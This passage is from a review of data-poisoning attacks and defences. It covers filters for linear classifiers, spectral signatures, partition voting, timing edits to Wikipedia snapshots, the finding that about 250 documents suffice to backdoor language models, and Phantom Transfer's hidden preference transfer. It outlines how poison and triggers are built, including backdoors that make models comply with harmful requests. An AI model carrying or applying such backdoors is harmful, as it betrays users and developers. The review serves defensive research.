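None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the same filters. Even after they added a step to keep its poison within the distance and slab limits, the usual gradient-based attack did not raise the error on Enron above 10%. It moves each poisoned point separately from a different start, so the points end up far apart and look unusual. They turned this attack into the influence attack by adding the concentrated points, a smoothed loss and the new rounding method. Removing only the rounding method lowered the error by a few percentage points.

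Even with the improved rounding, the 2017 min-max attack reached only 10.0% on Enron against the loss filter, so the decoys account for most of the new version's advantage.

Adding ordinary messages with false labels did even less damage. Even when Koh and colleagues let the attacker choose messages from the test set and used only the distance filter, 3% poison raised the error by just two percentage points. False labels did more damage in the filtered spam tests by Paudice and colleagues, but the attacker in those tests added 20% poison. To do much damage with only 3% of the data, an attacker apparently has to control the contents of the messages as well as the labels.

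### What the filters prevented

The attacks failed on one of the four main data sets, the digits 1 and 7, where the influence attack with 3% poison had no appreciable effect. On Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, it raised the error from 1% to 8%. These results agree with the 2017 certificates, which had ruled out large increases on both image sets at this level of poison.

The distance and slab filters weakened the attacks most. Without the distance filter, an attacker could change the model by any amount by placing a point far enough away. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every data set. With 1% poison on Dogfish, for example, the influence attack raised the error to 8% without the slab filter and 5% with it. The loss filter also helped on Enron, because rounding sometimes gave a poisoned message a high loss. The nearest-neighbour and subspace filters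 did not weaken the attacks.

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later ran all three attacks and a fourth that also aims for a chosen model. With 3% poison, the best attack raised the error on Enron, the most vulnerable dataset, from 2.9% to 34.8% with no filter, and from 3.2% to 28.8% with the distance and slab filters together. These two filters prevented about a fifth of the increase, which is a real benefit, but the resulting spam filter was still unusable. Suya and colleagues also criticise the 2017 and 2018 experiments for generating invalid poisoned points, but their own tests found Enron highly vulnerable too.

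### The attacker's knowledge

Few real attackers would know the whole clean training set, the test set and the exact training procedure. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that assuming this knowledge favours the attacker, but argue that a defence should hold even against an attacker who has it. They also point out that some attackers choose the test data themselves. For example, someone who wants a fake-news classifier to accept every page from one website knows which pages matter, while the defender does not.

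The first argument is reasonable for a defender who needs a guarantee, but less useful for estimating the damage a typical attacker would do. The researchers also measured the error on the same test messages they had used to make decoys and choose the best poison, so the error on other mail might be lower.

In some tests, the attacker was wrong about the training procedure. The attacker prepared poison for a fully optimised support vector machine, but the defender either stopped training after one pass through the data or used logistic regression instead. All three attacks remained effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter now prevented much of the damage. Whether poison passes that filter depends on the defender's exact model, and an attacker who isn't sure of the model can respond by choosing points with a lower loss. In all these tests, the attacker still knew the clean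 data.

### Stronger regularization can help the attacker

Regularization might defend against poisoning, because a penalty on large weights limits how far any one training item can change the model. To test this, the researchers kept the poison the same and varied the defender's penalty λ from 0.009 to 0.9. The attacker assumed a λ of 0.09.

With the distance filter, stronger regularization generally increased the error. A heavily penalized model has less freedom to fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data less well. A weaker penalty lets the model fit a small cluster of poison while changing less elsewhere. At λ = 0.009, the influence attack caused less than 10% error, but the min-max attack still caused 22%.

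This result suggests that the attacks don't depend on overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data. If they did, stronger regularization should have weakened them. However, stronger regularization sometimes made the loss filter more effective, because the changed model no longer fitted the poison. The best amount of regularization therefore depends on which filter the defender uses. Koh and colleagues suggest that defenders may want less regularization than they would otherwise choose.

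### Why some data sets resist

Koh and colleagues suspected that the Enron and IMDB datasets were easier to poison because they have more features and less clearly separated classes, but did not settle the question. Suya and colleagues investigated by measuring three quantities along the direction that a model trained on clean data uses to separate the classes. Separation is the distance between the two class averages, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and the permitted range is the distance between the most extreme points an attacker may add.

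The table gives their results for support vector machines with 3% poison and no filter. Adult is a set of census records. The last row is for Enron without the 3% of messages closest to the boundary between the classes.

| Data set | Error without poison | Increase in error (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
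| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, borderline messages removed | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

On Enron, an attacker may place points across a range about 100 times the distance between the classes. For the digits 1 and 7, the range is only about four times that distance. The distance and slab filters raised Enron's ratio of class distance to range from 0.01 to 0.11, which probably explains why they reduced the damage. They barely changed its ratio of class distance to spread, so ordinary spam and ham still overlapped heavily.

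A classifier's accuracy on clean data poorly predicts how well it resists poisoning. Removing borderline messages from the Enron dataset cut the classifier's error to 0.2% but left it just as easy to poison. On the Adult dataset, the classifier's error was already high before the attack, and poisoning barely changed it.

Suya and colleagues support the explanation with a proof for a simplified case, in which each item is a single number and each class follows a normal distribution. In this case, the most damaging poisoned points lie at the two ends of the permitted range and have the wrong labels. A wider range gives the attacker more influence, and the attack is usually harder when the classes are farther apart relative to their spread. They acknowledge that the evidence for real data is a correlation across a handful of data sets.

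### A filter that withstood these attacks

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, tested a different filter against the same attack methods. Steinhardt worked on both projects. Their filter looks for items that together pull the model in one direction:

1. Train a classifier on all the data.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on each item and subtract the average gradient of its class.
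3. Find the direction in which the resulting gradients vary most.
4. Score each item by the square of its gradient's component in that direction, and drop the items that score highest.
5. Retrain on the rest and repeat.

Poison made of many copies of one point should be easier for this filter to find, because the copies all pull the model in the same direction, and each added copy makes that direction stand out more. The researchers also prove that, for a version of the filter with a random cutoff, the limit on the damage does not grow with the number of features, provided the gradients of the clean data are not too spread out in any direction. Simpler outlier filters tolerate less poison as the number of features grows.

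The Sever paper reports the worst result from many attacks on the Enron spam dataset, generated by varying the attack method's settings. With 1% poison, the classifier's error was at most 7.3% after filtering with Sever, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the alternatives, which included filters based on distance and loss. Without poison, the error was 3%.

With 3% poison and two rounds of filtering, Sever's error was at most 7% on 42 of the 48 attacks and 13.5% on the worst one. In the other six attacks, the model initially classified some of the poison correctly, so those points had gradients of zero and the filter missed them. After the filter removed the other poison, the retrained model misclassified these points and their scores rose. A third round cut the error to 7.4% or less in all six.

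This is the best result against these attacks among the filters discussed here, but Diakonikolas and colleagues used the known amount of poison to decide how many items to drop. They also added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded. Although they picked the attack settings that hurt Sever most, the attack method was designed to pass other filters and placed no limit on Sever's own score. An adaptive poisoner could add that limit or hide more of the poison until later rounds. Koh and colleagues recommended attacking Sever directly to test its robustness.

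## Filtering the training data of deep networks and language models

A backdoor affects a deep network only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd pixel in an image. The network handles held-out data normally, so accuracy tests like RONI cannot detect the backdoor. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses outlier removal instead. Sever applies nearly the same outlier score to gradients.

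### Spectral signatures

The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the internal representation of every item with that label. This is the list of numbers that one of the network's later layers computes for the item.
3. Subtract the label's average representation from each one, and find the direction in which the results vary most.
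4. Score each item by the square of its component in that direction, and drop the items that score highest.
5. Train a new network on the rest.

The defender has to estimate the largest number of poisoned items a label could contain, and drops 1.5 times that many from every label.

Tran and colleagues used the network's learned representations because raw pixels vary too much for the poison to stand out. The trigger predicts the attacker's label so well that training amplifies its signal in the representations, which separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. They also tried a group of methods that includes Sever, but these did not reliably detect the backdoored images.

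Tran and colleagues prove when the score works. Let ε be the share of a label's items that are poisoned, and let σ² be the most that either the clean or the poisoned representations vary in any direction. The method separates the two groups almost completely if

(distance between the two groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

If 5% of the items are poisoned, the condition requires the averages to be about 11σ apart. If only 0.1% are poisoned, they must be about 77σ apart, because a few points add little to the variation in any direction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work at shorter distances.

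The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 wrongly labelled images, each with a small mark. The table gives four of their results.

| Attacker's label | Poisoned images added | Marked test images given that label | Poisoned images left after filtering | Marked test images given that label after retraining | Same rate for a network trained on clean data |
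|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The filter left the most poisoned images, 57, in the first row, where the backdoor had worked least well. Even these were too few to keep the backdoor working.

The filter also discards many clean images. With 500 poisoned images in one label, it removes 750 images from each of the ten labels, so at least 7,000 of the 7,500 removed images are clean. Accuracy on ordinary images still stayed between 92% and 93%. Tran and colleagues also tested whether poisoned images would be harder to detect in a varied class by merging cats and dogs into a single "pets" class. The filter still removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images.

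Tran and colleagues cite Steinhardt and colleagues' 2017 work on outlier removal, but they took their mathematics from robust statistics. Their work is therefore linked to Sever by shared methods and people. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models that process program code. Every backdoor attack tested on these models succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

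### Activation clustering and the need for assumptions

Activation clustering, a filter for backdoors that Bryant Chen, Nathalie Baracaldo and colleagues proposed in 2018, also examines a trained network's internal values. It splits the items of each class into two groups by those values and treats an unusually small group as suspect. Baracaldo had earlier led the work on an accuracy test for removing all the data from one source.

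Both filters assume that the network represents poisoned items differently from clean ones, and an attacker can try to prevent this. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that carry no visible trigger and have representations close to those of their labeled class. The researchers tested spectral signatures with the advantage of knowing which class contained the poison. That class had 100 poisoned images, and they let the filter flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it flagged none of the poisoned images, and at best it flagged about half.

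Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that this is a general problem, because no one can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without further assumptions about the data. Suppose one in twenty photographs labelled "bird" shows a garden feeder, and the network learns to call anything beside a feeder a bird. The training set would look the same whether an attacker planted those photographs or birdwatchers took them. A filter that removed them would have to assume something about how poison differs from ordinary data. Knowing who supplied the photographs would help, but the images don't contain that information.

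The gradient filter of Yang and colleagues relies on a different assumption, drawn from their finding that most of the poison in a targeted attack has no effect. When they trained a network from scratch on 500 poisoned images, about 8% of them were enough for the attack to succeed. These effective images had gradients unlike those of any other image, and removing them stopped the attack. Dropping the images with the highest loss or lowest confidence worked worse and removed more clean data. But when the defender trained only the last layer of an existing network, about 90% of the poison was effective, so a filter had to find much more of it.

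Yang and colleagues cite the 2008 paper by Cretu and colleagues alongside spectral signatures and activation clustering as defences that look for anomalies. The citation shows that deep-network researchers know of micro-model voting, but not that the newer filters were derived from it.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

A defender can also leave the poison in the training set and limit how many models it reaches. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this with a vote:

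1. Apply a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training item into a number. For images, they add up the pixel values.
2. Use the remainder when that number is divided by k to assign the item to one of k parts.
3. Train a separate model on each part.
4. Give each new input to all k models, and return the class with the most votes.

An item's part depends only on the item itself, so adding or deleting one item changes one part, one model and at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. The vote on a given input therefore cannot change until the attacker has added or deleted more than

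ρ = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

items. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 models classify an image of a digit. Thirty vote for 7, 12 vote for 1, and the rest are split among other digits. Ties go to the smaller digit, so t is 1 and ρ is ⌊(30 − 12 − 1)/2⌋, or 8. If eight poisoned items each turn a vote from 7 to 1, the count is 22 to 20 and the answer is still 7. With nine, the count is 21 to 21 and the answer becomes 1. Altering an existing image counts as one deletion and one addition, so this certificate covers four altered images.

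The certificate applies to a single input, unlike the limit on average loss that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated. It therefore covers targeted attacks, including the focused attacks that RONI misses. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained without poison. This is because the vote on an input that contains the trigger has its own certificate.

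The next table shows how well the method worked on three sets of images. The median certificate is the largest number of training images that can be added or deleted while the method still guarantees a correct answer for half of the test images.

| Data set | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
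| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

The method works well on the digits. With 3,000 parts, each model trains on about 20 images and is wrong half the time, but the vote is right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from small parts. The guarantee covers nine of its 50,000 images, and the accuracy of 70% is far below the 93% that Tran and colleagues got from a different network trained on the whole set. With k parts, the largest possible certificate is k/2. Using more parts raises this limit but weakens each model, so the median certificate on CIFAR-10 falls.

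Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn general features from the full set of unlabelled images, and each model needs its own part of the training data only for the labels. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version kept 89% accuracy, with a median certificate of 392 changed labels. It would not help against a dictionary attack, because the labels in that attack are correct.

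### How the two votes differ

Deep Partition Aggregation resembles micro-model voting, but the models vote on different things and the two methods divide the data differently.

| | Micro-model voting | Deep Partition Aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Data divided by | time | content |
| Models vote on | training items | new inputs |
| Poisoned items | removed if the vote goes against them | stay in the training data |
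| After training | one final model | all the models remain in use |
| A thousand different attack items in one hour | reach one or two models | can reach every model |
| One identical item repeated every hour | reaches every model | reaches one model |

The last two rows divide the data in opposite ways. Time slices confine a burst of attacks to the period when it occurred, while content-based parts keep exact copies of an item together. An attacker who knew about the hash function could slightly alter the copies until they landed in different parts. The certificate would still hold, because it counts added items without assuming where they land. Micro-model voting has no such guarantee, but it can remove a burst of any size.

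Levine and Feizi trace their method to bagging, in which each model trains on a random sample of the data, and to their own earlier defence against altered test images. They cite a 2011 proposal to use bagging against poisoning, but not the work of Cretu and colleagues. The closest reference is a 2016 paper on evading malware detectors, co-written by Stavrou, one of the designers of micro-model voting. The two voting methods are alike, but the citations don't show that one came from the other.

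Ordinary bagging would give a weak guarantee against poisoning because accuracy is often best when each model trains on half the data, and one poisoned item then reaches half of the models. If each model trains on a separate part of the data, a poisoned item reaches only one model, but each model has less to learn from. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) eases this trade-off by using each item to train several models in a fixed pattern.

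There may be little room for further improvement. If a model needs at least 1,000 images to learn a task, a set of 50,000 can be split to train at most 50 useful models, so about 25 poisoned images could change their vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no defence can do better than such a vote by more than a constant factor, but the argument depends on an unproved conjecture and on using models that learn from as little data as possible.

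### Poison timed for a web snapshot

Micro-model voting removes attacks that appear only briefly, but the way developers collect web data can make a brief attack permanent. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for Wikipedia, which many language models train on. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. A snapshot keeps whatever an article contained at that time, so someone who edits an article just before it is copied gets the text into the training data even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site.

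The copying took nearly a day and followed a predictable order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. They did not edit any articles. From 18 months of past edits, they found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Combining the two measurements, they estimated conservatively that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the English Wikipedia in one snapshot.

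They propose two changes to the timing. One is to copy the articles in random order. If the copying takes 24 hours and an edit survives for one hour, the chance that it is present when its article is copied falls to about 4%. The other is to delay new edits and leave out any that trusted moderators revert in the meantime. Judging by past edits, a one-hour delay would stop about two thirds of the edits that volunteers eventually revert, and a longer delay would stop more. Neither change stops an edit that nobody recognises as harmful.

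A delay, like a vote over time slices, relies on the idea that lasting content is more trustworthy than content that appears briefly. Carlini and colleagues arrived at it by studying how datasets are collected, so the two methods are again only similar. A defender could be stricter and keep only text that appears in several snapshots in a row. As with micro-models, the attacker could then repeat the edit before each snapshot, and new legitimate text would be left out until it had appeared in enough of them.

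Image datasets have a related weakness, because many of them list only web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images later. If the owner of an address lets it lapse in the meantime, a new owner can put up a different image. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of 400 million images. In a private copy, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, and the trained model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. They found no sign that anyone had attacked these datasets this way.

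The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image changes at all, and to discard any download that does not match. Six of the ten datasets the researchers examined now support this. The check also removes legitimate data, because websites often resize or compress their images. More than 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed within months, but the researchers found nothing malicious in the sample of websites they inspected.

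### The usual filters for language-model data

Developers also filter web text before training a language model on it, mainly to improve its quality. Deduplication removes repeated documents and passages, which waste computing time and make the model more likely to memorise them. A perplexity filter removes garbled text by measuring how improbable each text is under an existing language model. A quality classifier keeps text that resembles a trusted collection, such as encyclopedia articles.

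Each of these filters resembles an older defence. Deduplication would remove concentrated poison if the copies were identical. A perplexity filter scores text by its probability, as Eskin's method did with word tags, and a quality classifier compares new data with trusted data, as Paudice and colleagues did. But developers built the filters to remove copied pages, junk and poor writing, and poison written in fluent, original prose is none of these.

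These filters also tend to discard unusual legitimate data, as the older ones do. Carlini and colleagues quote a warning from Birhane and colleagues that filtering without careful analysis is likely to erase the experiences of marginalised groups. For example, a quality classifier trained on encyclopedia articles may reject text written in a dialect.

### About 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poison a language model's training data must contain for a backdoor to work. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used more text for the larger ones. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary document, the trigger and random text.

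The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. In these experiments, the backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

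When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the share a filter must remove depends on how many the attacker plants. If the attacker plants 250, a filter that removes more than 60% of them leaves fewer than 100, which was too few in these experiments. If the attacker plants 2,500, the filter must remove more than 96%. The detection rate therefore matters more than the false positive rate, since a developer with hundreds of millions of documents can do without 1% of them.

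These numbers also make methods for smaller models hard to carry over. If documents average 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the largest model's training set held about 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million was poisoned. At that share, the condition for spectral signatures requires a distance of about 2,450σ between clean and poisoned documents, compared with 11σ when 5% of documents are poisoned. Deep Partition Aggregation would need at least 500 separate language models to guarantee an answer against 250 added documents, and each would train on at most 1/500 of the text.

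Souly and colleagues tested no data filters. A perplexity filter would probably have caught the random text, but deduplication would probably have missed it because every document was different. They also trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger. Such poison can be fluent, so a perplexity filter might well miss it.

In the language-switching experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted during the original training survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. They studied only simple backdoors, and they say their results fall short of a complete attack on a deployed model. The work shows that a small amount of poison can be enough to plant a backdoor, but not that the poison would get past a developer's filters.

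### A test of eleven defences

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters directly. They built on subliminal learning, a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In one experiment, training on strings of numbers made a model favour owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different families, which made it less useful to an attacker.

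In the new attack, a teacher model was told to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and wrote short answers to ordinary questions. The researchers removed every answer that mentioned or visibly praised the target, then fine-tuned other models on the rest, which typically were answers like a temperature in Fahrenheit. They then asked each trained model 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, religion or country, depending on the target, and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on a neutral teacher's answers almost never named it.

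The attack usually worked even when the teacher and the trained model came from different companies. Draganov and colleagues applied eleven defences to the data, one of them a control that dropped 10% of the examples at random. Several had far more information than a real defender would. The informed word filter compared word frequencies with those in a clean version of the same data. The informed judge was a language model that was given the target and an explanation of how the attack worked. The classifier was trained on labelled examples of the poison. Another defence used a different model to reword every answer.

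The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on data that Google's Gemma 3 had written.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Informed word filter | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewording every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
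| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

With only 50 questions, differences of about ten points may be due to chance. No defence stopped the attack for all four targets. The word filters and judges flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which they wrongly flagged clean data.

Rewording is a partial defence, but far from a dependable one. It cut the rate by half or more for three of the four targets. With the larger GPT-4.1, it lowered the rate from 80% to 60% for Reagan and from 33% to 8% for Stalin. Draganov and colleagues call the benefits of both the judge and rewording marginal, which seems too harsh on rewording.

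The results for activation clustering and spectral signatures are weaker evidence than they seem. In the main experiments, all the training examples came from the biased teacher, so there was no clean majority for the poisoned examples to differ from. The researchers also took their representations from a separate, general-purpose text model, whereas Tran and colleagues used the network trained on the poisoned data, because training amplifies a trigger. The test shows that these filters fail on a fully poisoned set, but not how well they would work if a few poisoned examples were mixed into clean data.

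The attack also needs a large share of the data. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. The main danger is therefore a supplier who provides much of a fine-tuning set. Someone who can add only a few pages to the web would probably have little effect.

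### Filters that worked

Draganov and colleagues first tested their filters on other attacks, where the filters did well. One dataset contained a backdoor with the made-up trigger word "BadMagick". A word-frequency filter given no information about the attack removed every poisoned example and no clean ones. A judge, also given no such information, caught every poisoned example but flagged 6% of the clean ones.

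Less obvious attacks required a better-informed filter. The informed word filter and the informed judge both removed every example from a set of facts about Hitler that leads a model to adopt his persona. On a set about Israeli dishes, the informed judge removed every example, but the word filter found none. The researchers also rebuilt two attacks that hide information in harmless-looking variations of a model's answers. A judge given the code removed all 1,035 encoded examples from each set and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

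These tests are good evidence that simple filters can stop poison with a conspicuous trigger, but weaker evidence about subtle poison, because the successful judges knew what to look for. None of the attackers in these tests adapted the poison to the filter. An attacker could, for example, replace an invented trigger word with a common one.

Draganov and colleagues do not know which features of the text carry the preference in their attack. They suggest that language models learn similar associations between wording and subjects, which would explain why the effect transfers between model families and partly persists after rewording. They tested only short answers and did not measure whether human reviewers could spot the poison.

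They recommend recording where data comes from and auditing the trained model, in addition to filtering. When they asked models directly about their preferences, a judge found something wrong in every evaluation of a model poisoned with the standard attack, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questions were much less effective against a version of the attack in which the preference appeared only after a trigger.
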